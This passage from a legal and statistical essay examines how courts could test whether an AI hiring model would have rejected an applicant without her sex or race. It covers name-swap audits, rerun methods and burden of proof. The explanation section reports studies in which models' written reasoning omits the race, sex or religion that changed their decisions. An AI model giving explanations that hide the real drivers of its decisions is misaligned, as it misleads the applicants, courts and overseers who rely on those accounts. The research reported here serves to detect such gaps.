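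If changing the name changes the acceptance rate, the flip rate is at least the difference between the two acceptance rates. A model that accepts 50% of applications under women's names and 53% of the same applications under men's names must have changed at least 3% of its decisions. It may have changed many more if some flips in opposite directions cancelled out.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries that four models wrote for someone else to judge. Changing the name left the facts largely the same but slightly altered the language of praise and criticism, mainly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, those decisions were unstable in both directions. The researchers warn that conventional fairness audits might miss this instability.

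### Average effects in hiring

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, across 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two invented candidates whose résumés stated their sex, their race and whether they had a disability. The candidates in each pair also had different qualifications, so the researchers estimated statistically how much each characteristic affected the choice.

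Most of the models had gone through alignment training, which adapts a model to human norms and preferences. These aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. All three effects were statistically significant. Every aligned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but the models differed on disability. In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

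A 13% advantage means the model picks a woman over an equally qualified man only about 53 times in 100. If she were a man, her chance would be 50%, so her sex changes at least 3 choices in 100.

The study also compared aligned models with the same models before alignment training. After training, the advantage for women was 396% larger, the advantage for Black candidates 413% larger and the penalty for disability 152% larger. But the earlier versions had barely responded to anything in the résumés, and the weight on qualifications also grew, by between 235% and 352%. Relative to qualifications, sex and race therefore mattered somewhat more after training, and disability mattered less.

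Yu and colleagues built 60,884 résumés to match US population statistics for five occupations, rather than swapping names, and estimated how sex and race affected the scores by different routes. Among the four models that read text, the total effect of being a man ranged from −2.8 points on a 100-point scale, for construction labourers scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to +2.4 points, for accountants scored by Mistral 7B. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

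An average can also mislead when opposing effects cancel out. When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, the total effect of being a man was only −0.03 points. But men's education and experience raised their scores by 1.6 points, their names and addresses lowered them by 0.8, and a remaining "direct" effect lowered them by 0.9. The researchers found this kind of cancellation between direct and indirect effects in six of 120 combinations of model, occupation, attribute and résumé format.

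The direct effect is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé did not state the applicant's sex or race, and concluded that the models had inferred it. But a model can infer sex only from what is in the résumé, and the analysis sorted first names into broad groups such as "male-typical" and "neutral", so part of the direct effect may be an effect of names that these groups did not capture.

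The researchers also tested models on images of résumés with and without a photo. For construction labourers, adding synthetic photos raised men's advantage under one model, InternVL2-8B, from 0.07 to 7.2 points. An operator that tested only the text version would have missed this increase.

### How many decisions change

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, measured both scores and flips. They tested three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, collecting 7,909 decisions about hiring, loans and medical triage. Each invented profile appeared under White, Black and Hispanic names for men and for women. The models made each decision in a single request without using tools, although the paper calls them agents.

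The researchers analysed 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. For each, they compared decisions under white men's names with decisions under each of the other kinds of name, and measured how often the decision flipped. The highest flip rate within a combination ranged from 0% to 21%. Haiku had the highest rate, with decisions flipping for about five of 24 hiring profiles.

However, Haiku's scores also varied from one rerun to the next. For a typical hiring profile, the highest and lowest scores across the six kinds of name were 10 to 15 points apart, but scoring the same profile six times under one name would have produced about the same spread. Most of the variation therefore looks like randomness rather than a response to the name.

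Only four combinations showed a consistent difference between groups, all in hiring. Profiles with white men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one, Sonnet accepted 50% of profiles under white men's names and 65% under Black women's. In the other three, the decision changed for only about one profile in 24. Haiku changed more decisions than that but didn't consistently favour any group.

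Morla and colleagues also corrected an error in their first draft that an expert witness could easily repeat. They had compared the spread of scores across six kinds of name with the difference between two reruns. Six random scores spread out more than two do, by a factor of about 2.25 if they follow a bell curve. This mismatch accounted for nearly all of the draft's ratio of roughly 2.4, which had looked like bias.

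The same problem affects decisions. If a model accepts an application with probability p, whatever the name, the chance that n runs do not all agree is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10%, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs do not all agree 47% of the time. An auditor who tried six names could therefore report that nearly half the decisions "depended on the name" even if the model ignored names completely.

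Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a model that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job description (*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, 2026). They used 100 neutral résumés for each of five jobs, and nine variants of each résumé with different mixes of sex, origin, age, home location, languages and disability. The average score rose by at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten.

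Those flip rates look low because most of the 100 candidates were never close to the top ten. A rate of 3.2% means that 16 of 500 decisions changed. Eight people dropped off the five shortlists and eight others replaced them. The shortlists had 50 places in total, so 16% of the people on them lost their place.

A more serious weakness is that the design ranked each résumé only against others with the same variant, so flips in and out had to balance. If the model had taken 5 points off every woman's score, the women's order would have stayed the same and the flip rate would have been zero. The test can show that a ranking is unstable, but not that a woman would lose her place to a man.

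*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* avoids this by using a fixed cutoff. Its main test used a simple statistical model trained on census data, rather than a language model, with a high income standing in for being hired. Resetting sex, race and age together changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. Rejections became acceptances in only 0.9% of all decisions, while acceptances became rejections in 7.1%, so the overall flip rate is a poor measure of how many rejected people were harmed. Resetting all three attributes at once also hides which one mattered, which is a problem when age and sex claims follow different rules.

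### Studies that find little or no effect

The newest models may respond less to these signals. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that changing demographic details had no statistically significant effects on scores or ranks for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The changes altered GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as an ordinary rerun did, and GPT-6.1 Sol's less.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Asking for a rating rather than a ranking affected the results about as much as the demographic signals did.

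*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 400 first names from five racial and ethnic groups and found little or no average bias when the models had a clear job description. When the study asked models to invent names for people in various occupations, they rarely gave orthopaedic surgeons women's names. A model can evidently reproduce a stereotype in one task without applying it in another.

These results are good evidence against large average effects in the models tested, but they do not prove that the models are neutral. A small study can easily miss a moderate effect. Morla and colleagues calculated that their 24 hiring profiles gave a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 times the standard deviation of the rerun noise, but only a 66% chance of detecting one of 0.5 times.

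An unstable model is also a problem for an applicant near the cutoff. If rerunning the model changes the shortlist as much as changing names does, she might pass on one run and fail on the next with the same application.

### What else a name signals

Names signal class, familiarity and nationality as well as race. Morla and colleagues asked four models and ten people to judge the names they used. All of them identified the intended race, but their impressions of social class followed race closely. Two of the models also assumed that people with Hispanic names were born abroad in 70% and 100% of their ratings, compared with at most 10% for Black and White names. A low score for a Hispanic name could therefore reflect assumptions about immigration.

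Even the low scores for white men's names might be due to pronunciation, since human raters found these names harder to pronounce than most of the others. When the researchers removed every name with the hardest surname, white men still scored lowest in three of the four combinations. With only five names per group, though, they could not fully separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names.

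Stating race explicitly avoids some of this, but real applicants seldom do so, and the result can depend on how race is signalled. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* found that a model called JEV scored applicants with Asian names 0.11 points lower than those with White names, but stating that an applicant was Asian had a negligible effect. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues compared different signals of the same group across 14.8 million prompts. They found that both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal.

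Swapping a name also leaves any other proxies in the résumé unchanged. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could often infer an applicant's ethnic background from résumés with the identifying details removed, but cautions that this does not establish any effect on hiring.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | What changed | Average effect | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stated sex, race and disability | Women selected 13% more often, Black candidates 8% more, disabled candidates 6% less | At least 3% for sex, between equal candidates |
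| Yu and colleagues | Sex or race, with realistic differences in other facts | −2.8 to +2.4 points for men, in text models | Not measured |
| Morla and colleagues | Names | White men lowest by 1.4 to 2.7 points in four of 34 combinations | 0% to 21%, including random variation |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Several characteristics at once | At most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* | Names and stated attributes | None significant for the two GPT-6 models | About as many as in reruns |

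Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the task. Wang and colleagues made each model choose between two people, so even a slight preference could decide a close choice. A model that scores one résumé at a time may give both people the same score. Their sample was also far larger, which let them detect effects that a study with 24 profiles would miss. They stated each attribute in a separate block of the résumé, which may have drawn more attention to it than a name would.

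The studies also tested different models. Wang and colleagues tested the GPT-5 generation and its contemporaries, while several of the models in Yu and colleagues' study were older and smaller. No study here ran the same test on all of them, so these results don't establish that newer models are fairer.

Flip rates depend heavily on how many applicants are borderline. Haiku accepted 99% of the hiring profiles that Morla and colleagues had designed as clear acceptances, 51% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clear rejections. Almost all the flips must therefore have come from the borderline group. If changing the name flips 20% of borderline decisions and no others, the flip rate is 10% when half the applicants are borderline and 1% when one in 20 is. Flip rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used similar applicants and cutoffs.

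### From invented applicants to real ones

A model may behave differently in an employer's system than in a test. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring disparities in simple tests but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail. A model could therefore pass an audit that uses a short, generic prompt and still discriminate when an employer uses it.

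*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by contrast, covers about 4.2 million real applications but no swaps. The pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the EEOC's threshold of 0.8. But this overall ratio hid disparities in individual positions. Among positions with enough data, about 11% showed a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants.

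A name-swap audit could not have found this, because the models scored how applicants played online games and never used their names. But a same-decision defence concerns one real applicant and the system that rejected her, so neither an audit of invented applicants nor a comparison of selection rates can settle it.

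## What evidence would prove that a model would have decided the same way?

To prove what would have happened to a real applicant, an operator has to start with her own application and the system that rejected it. Ferguson notes that courts have no guidance on what evidence is enough for a same-decision defence. But Brennan's opinion in *Price Waterhouse* required a lawful reason that operated at the time and was sufficient on its own. For a model, that suggests a procedure:

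1. Keep the model, its instructions, its settings and the applicant's inputs exactly as they were on the day.
2. Change only the protected attribute and the inputs that signal it, such as her name and pronouns.
3. Run the application again, many times if the output varies.
4. Work out what any person who acted on the output would have done with the new one.

An expert could resubmit a rejected woman's résumé with a man's name, or in a neutral version with initials and no pronouns. If the system still rejects her, the lawful reasons were enough without the unlawful one. The neutral version fits the 1991 Act better because it removes her sex instead of replacing it. But a résumé with only initials is unusual in itself, so it makes sense to run both versions.

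### Keeping the model that made the decision

An operator can save a simple scoring formula and run it again years later, but it is much harder to preserve a language model rented from another company. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four such models in September 2025 by asking them to invest in invented start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

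The fourth model, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, and Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. Its overall pattern of preferences had changed (p = 0.005). In 2025 it had offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than White Americans, and in 2026 that advantage had disappeared. However, no single change remained significant once Facchini allowed for differences between individual names and for the number of tests. Facchini's 2025 records also lacked the identifier that a provider returns to show which model has answered. An operator with the same gap would struggle to prove that it had rerun the right model.

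None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a model will stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they withdraw a generally available model, but each gave only three months for a model in the study. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. Hopkins waited about seven years for her partnership, so a provider could easily withdraw a model before a similar case ended. An operator that expects to rely on this defence would do better to run a model whose weights it holds.

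Even then, the operator needs good records. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends keeping the exact versions of the model and its software, the settings, and digital fingerprints of every prompt and output. It warns that these records do not guarantee an identical rerun, which may also require the state of the random number generator and a record of which requests the computer processed together. Some settings are outside the operator's control. According to Google documentation cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026), models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward ignore the "temperature" setting, which normally controls how random the output is.

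### The person who acted on the score

Ferguson quotes *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a Supreme Court case about bias against military service in which a supervisor made a biased report to a more senior manager. If the employer investigates but takes the report into account, the report may remain a cause of the dismissal, unless the employer finds that the dismissal was entirely justified without it. By the same reasoning, if a recruiter relies on a woman's lowered score when rejecting her, the recruiter's agreement with the score does not remove its influence.

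The operator could instead show how its recruiters treated other applicants. Suppose the woman scored 66 and would have scored 71 without the penalty. If recruiters advanced only 30% of the men who scored 71, they would probably have rejected her even without the penalty. Women who scored 71 are the wrong comparison, because they would have scored 76 without the penalty.

This is closer to the objective evidence Brennan wanted than a recruiter's own account would be. But it is only an average, and the applicant could reply that she had the same experience as the men the recruiters advanced.

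### Why a new model is weak evidence

If an operator can't rerun the old model, testing a newer one shows only what the operator could have decided, not what it would have decided, which is what the defence requires. In Facchini's study, DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, while its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite group's advantage shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400. An expert who tested only the successor would have overestimated the older model's preference for elite founders in choosing whom to fund and underestimated it in setting amounts.

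Retraining also gives the operator several attempts. Suppose random choices during training mean that a lawful model would reject the applicant 30% of the time. If the operator trains ten models, the chance that at least one rejects her is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

An operator that retrains its model several times without the protected attribute could show the court only a version that reaches the same decision. Retraining is sometimes unavoidable, such as when a model has learned to penalise a protected group through career gaps. The operator should then commit to a training procedure in advance and report every result.

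If a current model justifies an earlier rejection by listing faults in the application, the list does not show that any of those faults led to the rejection.

### When the model gives different answers

Many language models generate text partly at random. Suppose such a model originally rejected a woman, and that it rejects her in 90% of reruns with her actual input and 50% with a neutral input. The court wants to know whether the model would have accepted her originally if it had received the neutral input.

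*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that a result that occurred would not have occurred without a given cause. The reruns cannot give this probability exactly, because nobody can see the same run with both inputs, but they do set limits on it.

Imagine 100 runs in which we could see both results. The model rejects her as she is in 90 runs and accepts the neutral version in 50. At most, all 50 of those acceptances fall among the 90 rejections. At least 40 of them must, because there are only ten other runs. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 40/90 and 50/90:

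(0.9 − 0.5) / 0.9 = 0.44

(1 − 0.5) / 0.9 = 0.56

These bounds assume that nothing else affects both the input and the result, which is true here because the expert chooses the input.

The chance that the model would have made the same decision also lies between 44% and 56%. Each side needs more than 50% to prove its case, so neither can do it from the reruns alone, and the side with the burden of persuasion loses. The woman could therefore seek full remedies for sex discrimination under Title VII, but an age claim against a private employer would fail.

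Other rejection rates give clearer answers:

| Rejected as she is | Rejected with a neutral input | Probability of necessity | Who can prove their case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 67% to 78% | The applicant |
| 90% | 50% | 44% to 56% | Neither |
| 90% | 70% | 22% to 33% | The operator |
| 60% | 40% | 33% to 100% | Neither |

Reruns prove less when the original decision was more random. Suppose the model rejects a woman 90% of the time when her sex is included. Neither side can prove its case if the rejection rate without it is between 45% and 55%. If the model rejects her only 60% of the time with her sex included, that range widens to 30% to 70%. With only 100 reruns, a measured rate of 50% could also easily be wrong by 10 points, but with 10,000 the margin is about 1 point.

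Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if the cause more than doubled the risk. In the main example, the risk of rejection rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, so the woman would lose under that rule. The rule is cautious because more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%, but the probability can also be above 50% when the risk rises by less.

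The operator could argue that removing a penalty never turns an acceptance into a rejection. If so, the probability of necessity is exactly the lower figure, 44%, and the operator wins. This assumption is reasonable for a formula that subtracts 5 points and adds random noise. It is much less reasonable for a language model, since swapping names can change decisions in both directions.

### Rerunning the same random draw

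An expert could also try to hold the randomness fixed. Suppose the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and, on the woman's actual input, rejects her if the number is below 0.9. On a neutral input, it might reject her if the number is below 0.5, or it might reject her if the number is 0.5 or more. Either rule rejects her half the time. But if the original draw was 0.3, she would be rejected again under the first rule and pass under the second. The probability of necessity is 44% under the first rule and 56% under the second.

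Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed a way to rerun a language model on a changed prompt with the same random draws. Language models write by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reusing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, is not enough, because a changed prompt can contain a different number of tokens and the draws then no longer line up. Their method saves the generator's state at every step, which adds almost no overhead, and they ran it on two small open models. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) instead infers the draws afterwards from the text the model produced.

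Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on the rule that turns random numbers into words, because different rules can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Their own rule tends to keep the original word unless another has become relatively more likely. An operator that used a known rule when it made the decision, and saved the random state, could say exactly what its system would have done. If it chooses the rule during the lawsuit, that choice may determine the answer. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal structure can still help by narrowing Tian and Pearl's bounds.

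### Two places and four applicants

The comparison is harder when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose an employer has two jobs, and its model takes 5 points off every woman's score. Two women would have scored 73 and 71 without the penalty. Two men score 72 and 70.

| Applicant | Scores as used | Penalty removed for the second woman only | Penalty removed for both women |
|---|---|---|---|
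| First woman | 68 | 68 | 73, hired |
| Second woman | 66 | 71, hired | 71 |
| First man | 72, hired | 72, hired | 72, hired |
| Second man | 70, hired | 70 | 70 |

The second woman gets a job if an expert changes only her sex, but if the expert rescores everyone without the penalty, she comes third and doesn't get one.

*Price Waterhouse* does not settle which comparison is right. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the firm set no limit on the number of new partners, so Hopkins was not competing for a place. The second woman would rely on *Bostock*'s instruction to change one thing at a time. The employer would rely on the 1991 Act, under which the question is what it would have done "in the absence of the impermissible motivating factor". Without that motive, it would not have penalised either woman.

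The employer has the better argument about the same-decision defence. In the second woman's preferred comparison, she gets a job only because the model still penalises the first woman. That comparison also produces too many winners. If ten women would each have scored 71 without the penalty, each of them, rescored alone, would beat the man with 70, so all ten could prove they would have got the same job.

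But the second woman may be able to avoid the defence. The 1991 limit on remedies applies only to motivating-factor claims, and she could instead claim that her sex was a but-for cause of her rejection. If the court follows *Bostock* literally and changes only her sex, she wins that claim. The employer would have to persuade the court to remove the whole penalty when testing this claim too. It would also need to have kept every applicant's file, because it cannot rescore the competition from her records alone.

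### Who was harmed when many people sue?

Courts already have a method for separating a discriminatory policy from its effects on individuals. It comes from *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a national freight company. LexPlug's *Teamsters v. United States* recounts that the company had long hired Black and Spanish-surnamed workers for lower-paid jobs. Once the government proves a pattern of discrimination, the employer must show that it had lawful reasons for its individual decisions. In *Price Waterhouse*, Brennan cited *Teamsters* for the rule that courts cannot order relief such as back pay for people the employer shows were unaffected by the discrimination.

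Suppose 100 rejected women sue over the 5-point subtraction, and 90 of them would have failed anyway. They need to prove only once that the model used the subtraction. The operator then has to show which 90 it would have rejected regardless. If human managers had made the decisions, this could mean 100 disputes like the one over Hopkins, but an operator with a fixed formula and cutoff can rescore all 100 women in moments. The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* needs two runs per decision, so 200 runs would cover them all.

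Reruns can also help the women's lawyers decide whose cases to examine first. On census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the same method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, whereas choosing cases by group membership would have found 6%.

Randomness makes it harder to identify the victims. Suppose 100 women apply, and the model has a 90% chance of rejecting each of them as she is and a 50% chance with a neutral input. It rejects about 90 women, when a neutral version would have rejected about 50. The operator can see that women lost about 40 jobs to the penalty, but for each rejected woman the probability of necessity, meaning the chance that she would have been hired with a neutral input, is between 44% and 56%. If the operator had to prove a same decision for each of them, it would fail every time and owe compensation for about 90 jobs. If each woman had to prove that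 she would have been hired, nobody would receive anything. Dividing the value of 40 jobs among the 90 women would match the harm much better, and it would resemble the percentage reductions that British tribunals make.

### Can the model's own explanation prove its reasons?

In *Price Waterhouse*, Brennan wrote that sex plays a motivating part in a decision if, had someone asked the employer for its reasons at that moment and "received a truthful response", one of those reasons would have been that the applicant was a woman. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an operator may have a record of reasons from the moment of the decision. If that record mentions only the applicant's lack of experience, the operator will want to use it in court.

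A model's written reasoning can leave out the reason that mattered. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked the reasons models gave for their decisions. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10% to 11% more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

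Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They looked for factors that changed decisions but that the models cited in no more than 30% of the affected cases. When they added a sentence about an applicant's minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate rose by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. Given two applications with identical finances, it called the same level of debt a decisive problem in one and acceptable in the other.

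The models did cite many other factors that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, so written reasoning has some value. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the best argument for it in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether explanations from 18 models helped other models predict how the model that gave the explanation would respond to a slightly different case. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. In an income-prediction task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when sex or race changed than when neither changed.

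But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every model that used them. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. So even if explanations are useful on average, the explanation of the decision before a court may be wrong.

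It also matters whether the operator keeps the model's reasoning text or only its answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave open models misleading hints and checked whether they acknowledged the hints' influence. They did so in their reasoning text in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answers users see in only 28.6%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that had followed a hint and found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them, with rates from 19.6% to 94.7% depending on the model. These experiments used hints about exam questions, not applicants' race or sex, but they are a good reason to require operators to keep the reasoning as well as the answer.

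A statement in the model's reasoning that it marked an applicant down for being a woman is strong evidence for her, although an expert should confirm it with a rerun. The absence of any mention of her sex is weak evidence for the operator. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, likewise found only a limited correlation, mostly below 0.6, between bias in five models' reasoning and bias in their answers.

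Bias may even affect a decision through a reason that sounds lawful. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared a model's reasoning about the same eight résumés with the candidate presented as either a Black woman or a White man. It estimated that, on average, 77.5% of the effect of race and sex on the decisions occurred through particular kinds of sentence in the reasoning. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified, for example, strongly encouraged a rejection. Gesell had the same problem with the partners who called Hopkins abrasive, since a neutral word can express a judgement that depends on sex. An expert who reruns the model should therefore have it generate its reasoning again from the beginning. If the expert changed the applicant's name but kept the old reasoning, the test would leave most of the bias in place and could wrongly show that the model would have made the same decision.

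## Who must prove it when the operator controls the model?

Proving that the model would have made the same decision without the protected attribute requires rerunning the saved model on the applicant's own inputs. A rejected applicant usually has neither the model nor a record of its settings. An operator that rents its model may have only her application, because the vendor holds everything else.

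### Evidence that nobody hands over

This evidence can be hard to get, as Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday shows. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias-testing data and for data on people who had applied for jobs with its customers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that a magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the test data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but the judge did not think that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit waived the privilege.

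The applicant data belonged to Workday's customers. Their contracts allowed Workday to release the data under a court order, but the judge found that Workday did not control the data because it had no right to demand it from the customers. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to reach an agreement.

Applicants may not know whether a model scored them, because employers can switch Workday's AI features on or off. HR Dive reported that in 2025 the trial judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled those features.

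The privilege ruling is less helpful to an operator that wants to prove it would have made the same decision. Workday could keep its tests private because it was not relying on them in court. A party generally can't show a court favourable results and withhold the data behind them. The operator could still run new tests for the trial and keep the earlier ones private, so an applicant needs access to the model itself as well as to the operator's tests.

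### Should the operator carry the burden?

The operator chose the model, decides what to record and can negotiate the right to rerun it in its contract with the vendor. The applicant can't preserve evidence in advance. If she had the burden of persuasion, an operator would benefit from keeping poor records, because her claim would fail without the missing evidence.

Federal procedure only partly corrects this. Once a party expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant electronic records. But a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to keep them from the other side. An operator that overwrites its model every month, before anyone complains, has probably done nothing to justify that instruction.

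The operator's responsibility for the uncertainty is another reason to give it the burden of proof. An operator that did not know its model was biased is less blameworthy than the employer in *Transportation Management*, which had knowingly mixed lawful and unlawful motives. But the operator still chose to make decisions by a method it could not explain, and the applicant had no say in that choice.

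Employers can object that they would be paying people they never harmed, as in the earlier example of 100 women and a model whose answers vary. But if each of those women had the burden of proof instead, the ones who did lose jobs would get nothing. The applicant also has to prove that sex played a part before the employer has to prove anything about the result.

Cost is a more serious objection for small employers. A firm with 20 staff has little power to demand logs from a large vendor, and it may not be able to pass the cost on to the vendor. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that Title VII gave an airline no right to make its unions share the cost of discrimination they had agreed to. The same reasoning would probably protect a vendor unless the contract said otherwise. This is a good reason to make vendors liable too, but not a good reason to put the burden of proof on the applicant, who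 has no contract with the vendor.

Vendors will also say that their models are trade secrets, but an attribute-swap test does not require anyone to see the model's weights or training data. Under the court's supervision, an expert can submit an application twice, changing only the protected attribute, and compare the scores. The model is harder to keep secret when the expert has to trace a proxy through it or separate an old penalty from a real difference in performance.

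Putting the burden of proof on the operator also has a drawback for applicants, because the operator then designs the test. It can choose which proxies to change and how many reruns to report. The applicant therefore still needs access to the model, so that her own expert can check the operator's work.

None of this helps an applicant who cannot show that the model used her sex. In the United States, she bears that burden under every route.

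### The ordinary American route

Most American plaintiffs who lack direct evidence use the framework from *McDonnell Douglas*. In that case, an aircraft manufacturer had refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic who had taken part in protests against it after it laid him off. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) describes three steps:

1. The plaintiff produces enough evidence to suggest discrimination, for example that she was qualified for an open job and the employer rejected her in suspicious circumstances.
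2. The employer gives a lawful reason for rejecting her.
3. The plaintiff gets a chance to show that this reason was a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

At the second step, the employer must produce evidence of a reason for its decision, but it does not have to prove that the reason is true. The burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff throughout.

An operator can take that step very easily. It can truthfully say that the third woman in the running example scored 55 and that the cutoff was 70, without mentioning the 5-point subtraction. She could reply that the score already includes the discrimination, but only if she knew about the subtraction.

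| | *McDonnell Douglas* | Motivating factor |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff tries to prove | The employer's stated reason hides discrimination | Her sex played a part, even if other reasons did too |
| What the employer has to do | Produce evidence of a lawful reason | Prove a same decision if it wants to limit the remedies |
| Who loses if the evidence is even? | The plaintiff | The plaintiff on whether sex played a part, the employer on the same decision |

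Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the employer never has to prove what would have happened without the discrimination. If the plaintiff relies on that framework, an operator can therefore win without rerunning its model.

### A framework under pressure

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the Ohio agency that runs the state's juvenile prisons. The agency gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian woman and later gave her existing job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had no evidence of "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against a majority. The Supreme Court unanimously held that she did not need such evidence. Several of the audits described earlier found that language models slightly preferred women and Black candidates. A white man who challenges such a model now needs no more initial evidence than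 any other plaintiff.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, went further and questioned the whole framework. His main complaint was about summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the parties disagree about enough to need a trial. A plaintiff at that stage only has to show a genuine dispute about the facts, but the framework is worded in terms of proving pretext. Thomas also pointed out that the framework fits mixed-motive cases badly, because an employer's stated reason can be genuine without being the only one. He added that lower courts need not use the framework, since the Supreme Court has never required it.

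The Court has so far declined to revisit *McDonnell Douglas*. In *Licinio v. New York*, a former medical school dean asked the justices to overrule it. They refused on 12 January 2026 without requiring the other side to respond, according to Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*. In October they turned down a similar request in the case of a Black career counsellor whose employer had fired her (Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*).

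Appeals courts have started to loosen the framework anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* (2025) reported that the Fourth and Tenth Circuits had relaxed the pretext step, citing Justices Thomas and Gorsuch. Both cases could go to trial, including one brought by a professor who said her university paid her less than male colleagues. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits already allowed plaintiffs to prove discrimination in other ways. District judges are divided, even within Tennessee.

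The Eleventh Circuit has since applied this approach to a retaliation claim in *Ismael v. Roundtree*. The trial judge had ended the case because the plaintiff had not proved that his employer's explanation was false. The appeals court reversed, as Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas* recounts, and told judges to consider all the evidence together, including suspicious timing and departures from normal procedure.

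These changes could spread beyond Title VII, because courts also use the framework in cases about age, disability, housing and contracts (Congressional Research Service, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, 2026). Corbett's *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that employers will win far fewer cases before trial if the Supreme Court keeps removing judge-made rules. A woman challenging a model might then reach a jury with only a swap test or a pattern in the scores, even if the cutoff was genuine. She would still have to persuade the jury that the model used her sex.

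### Mobley v. Workday

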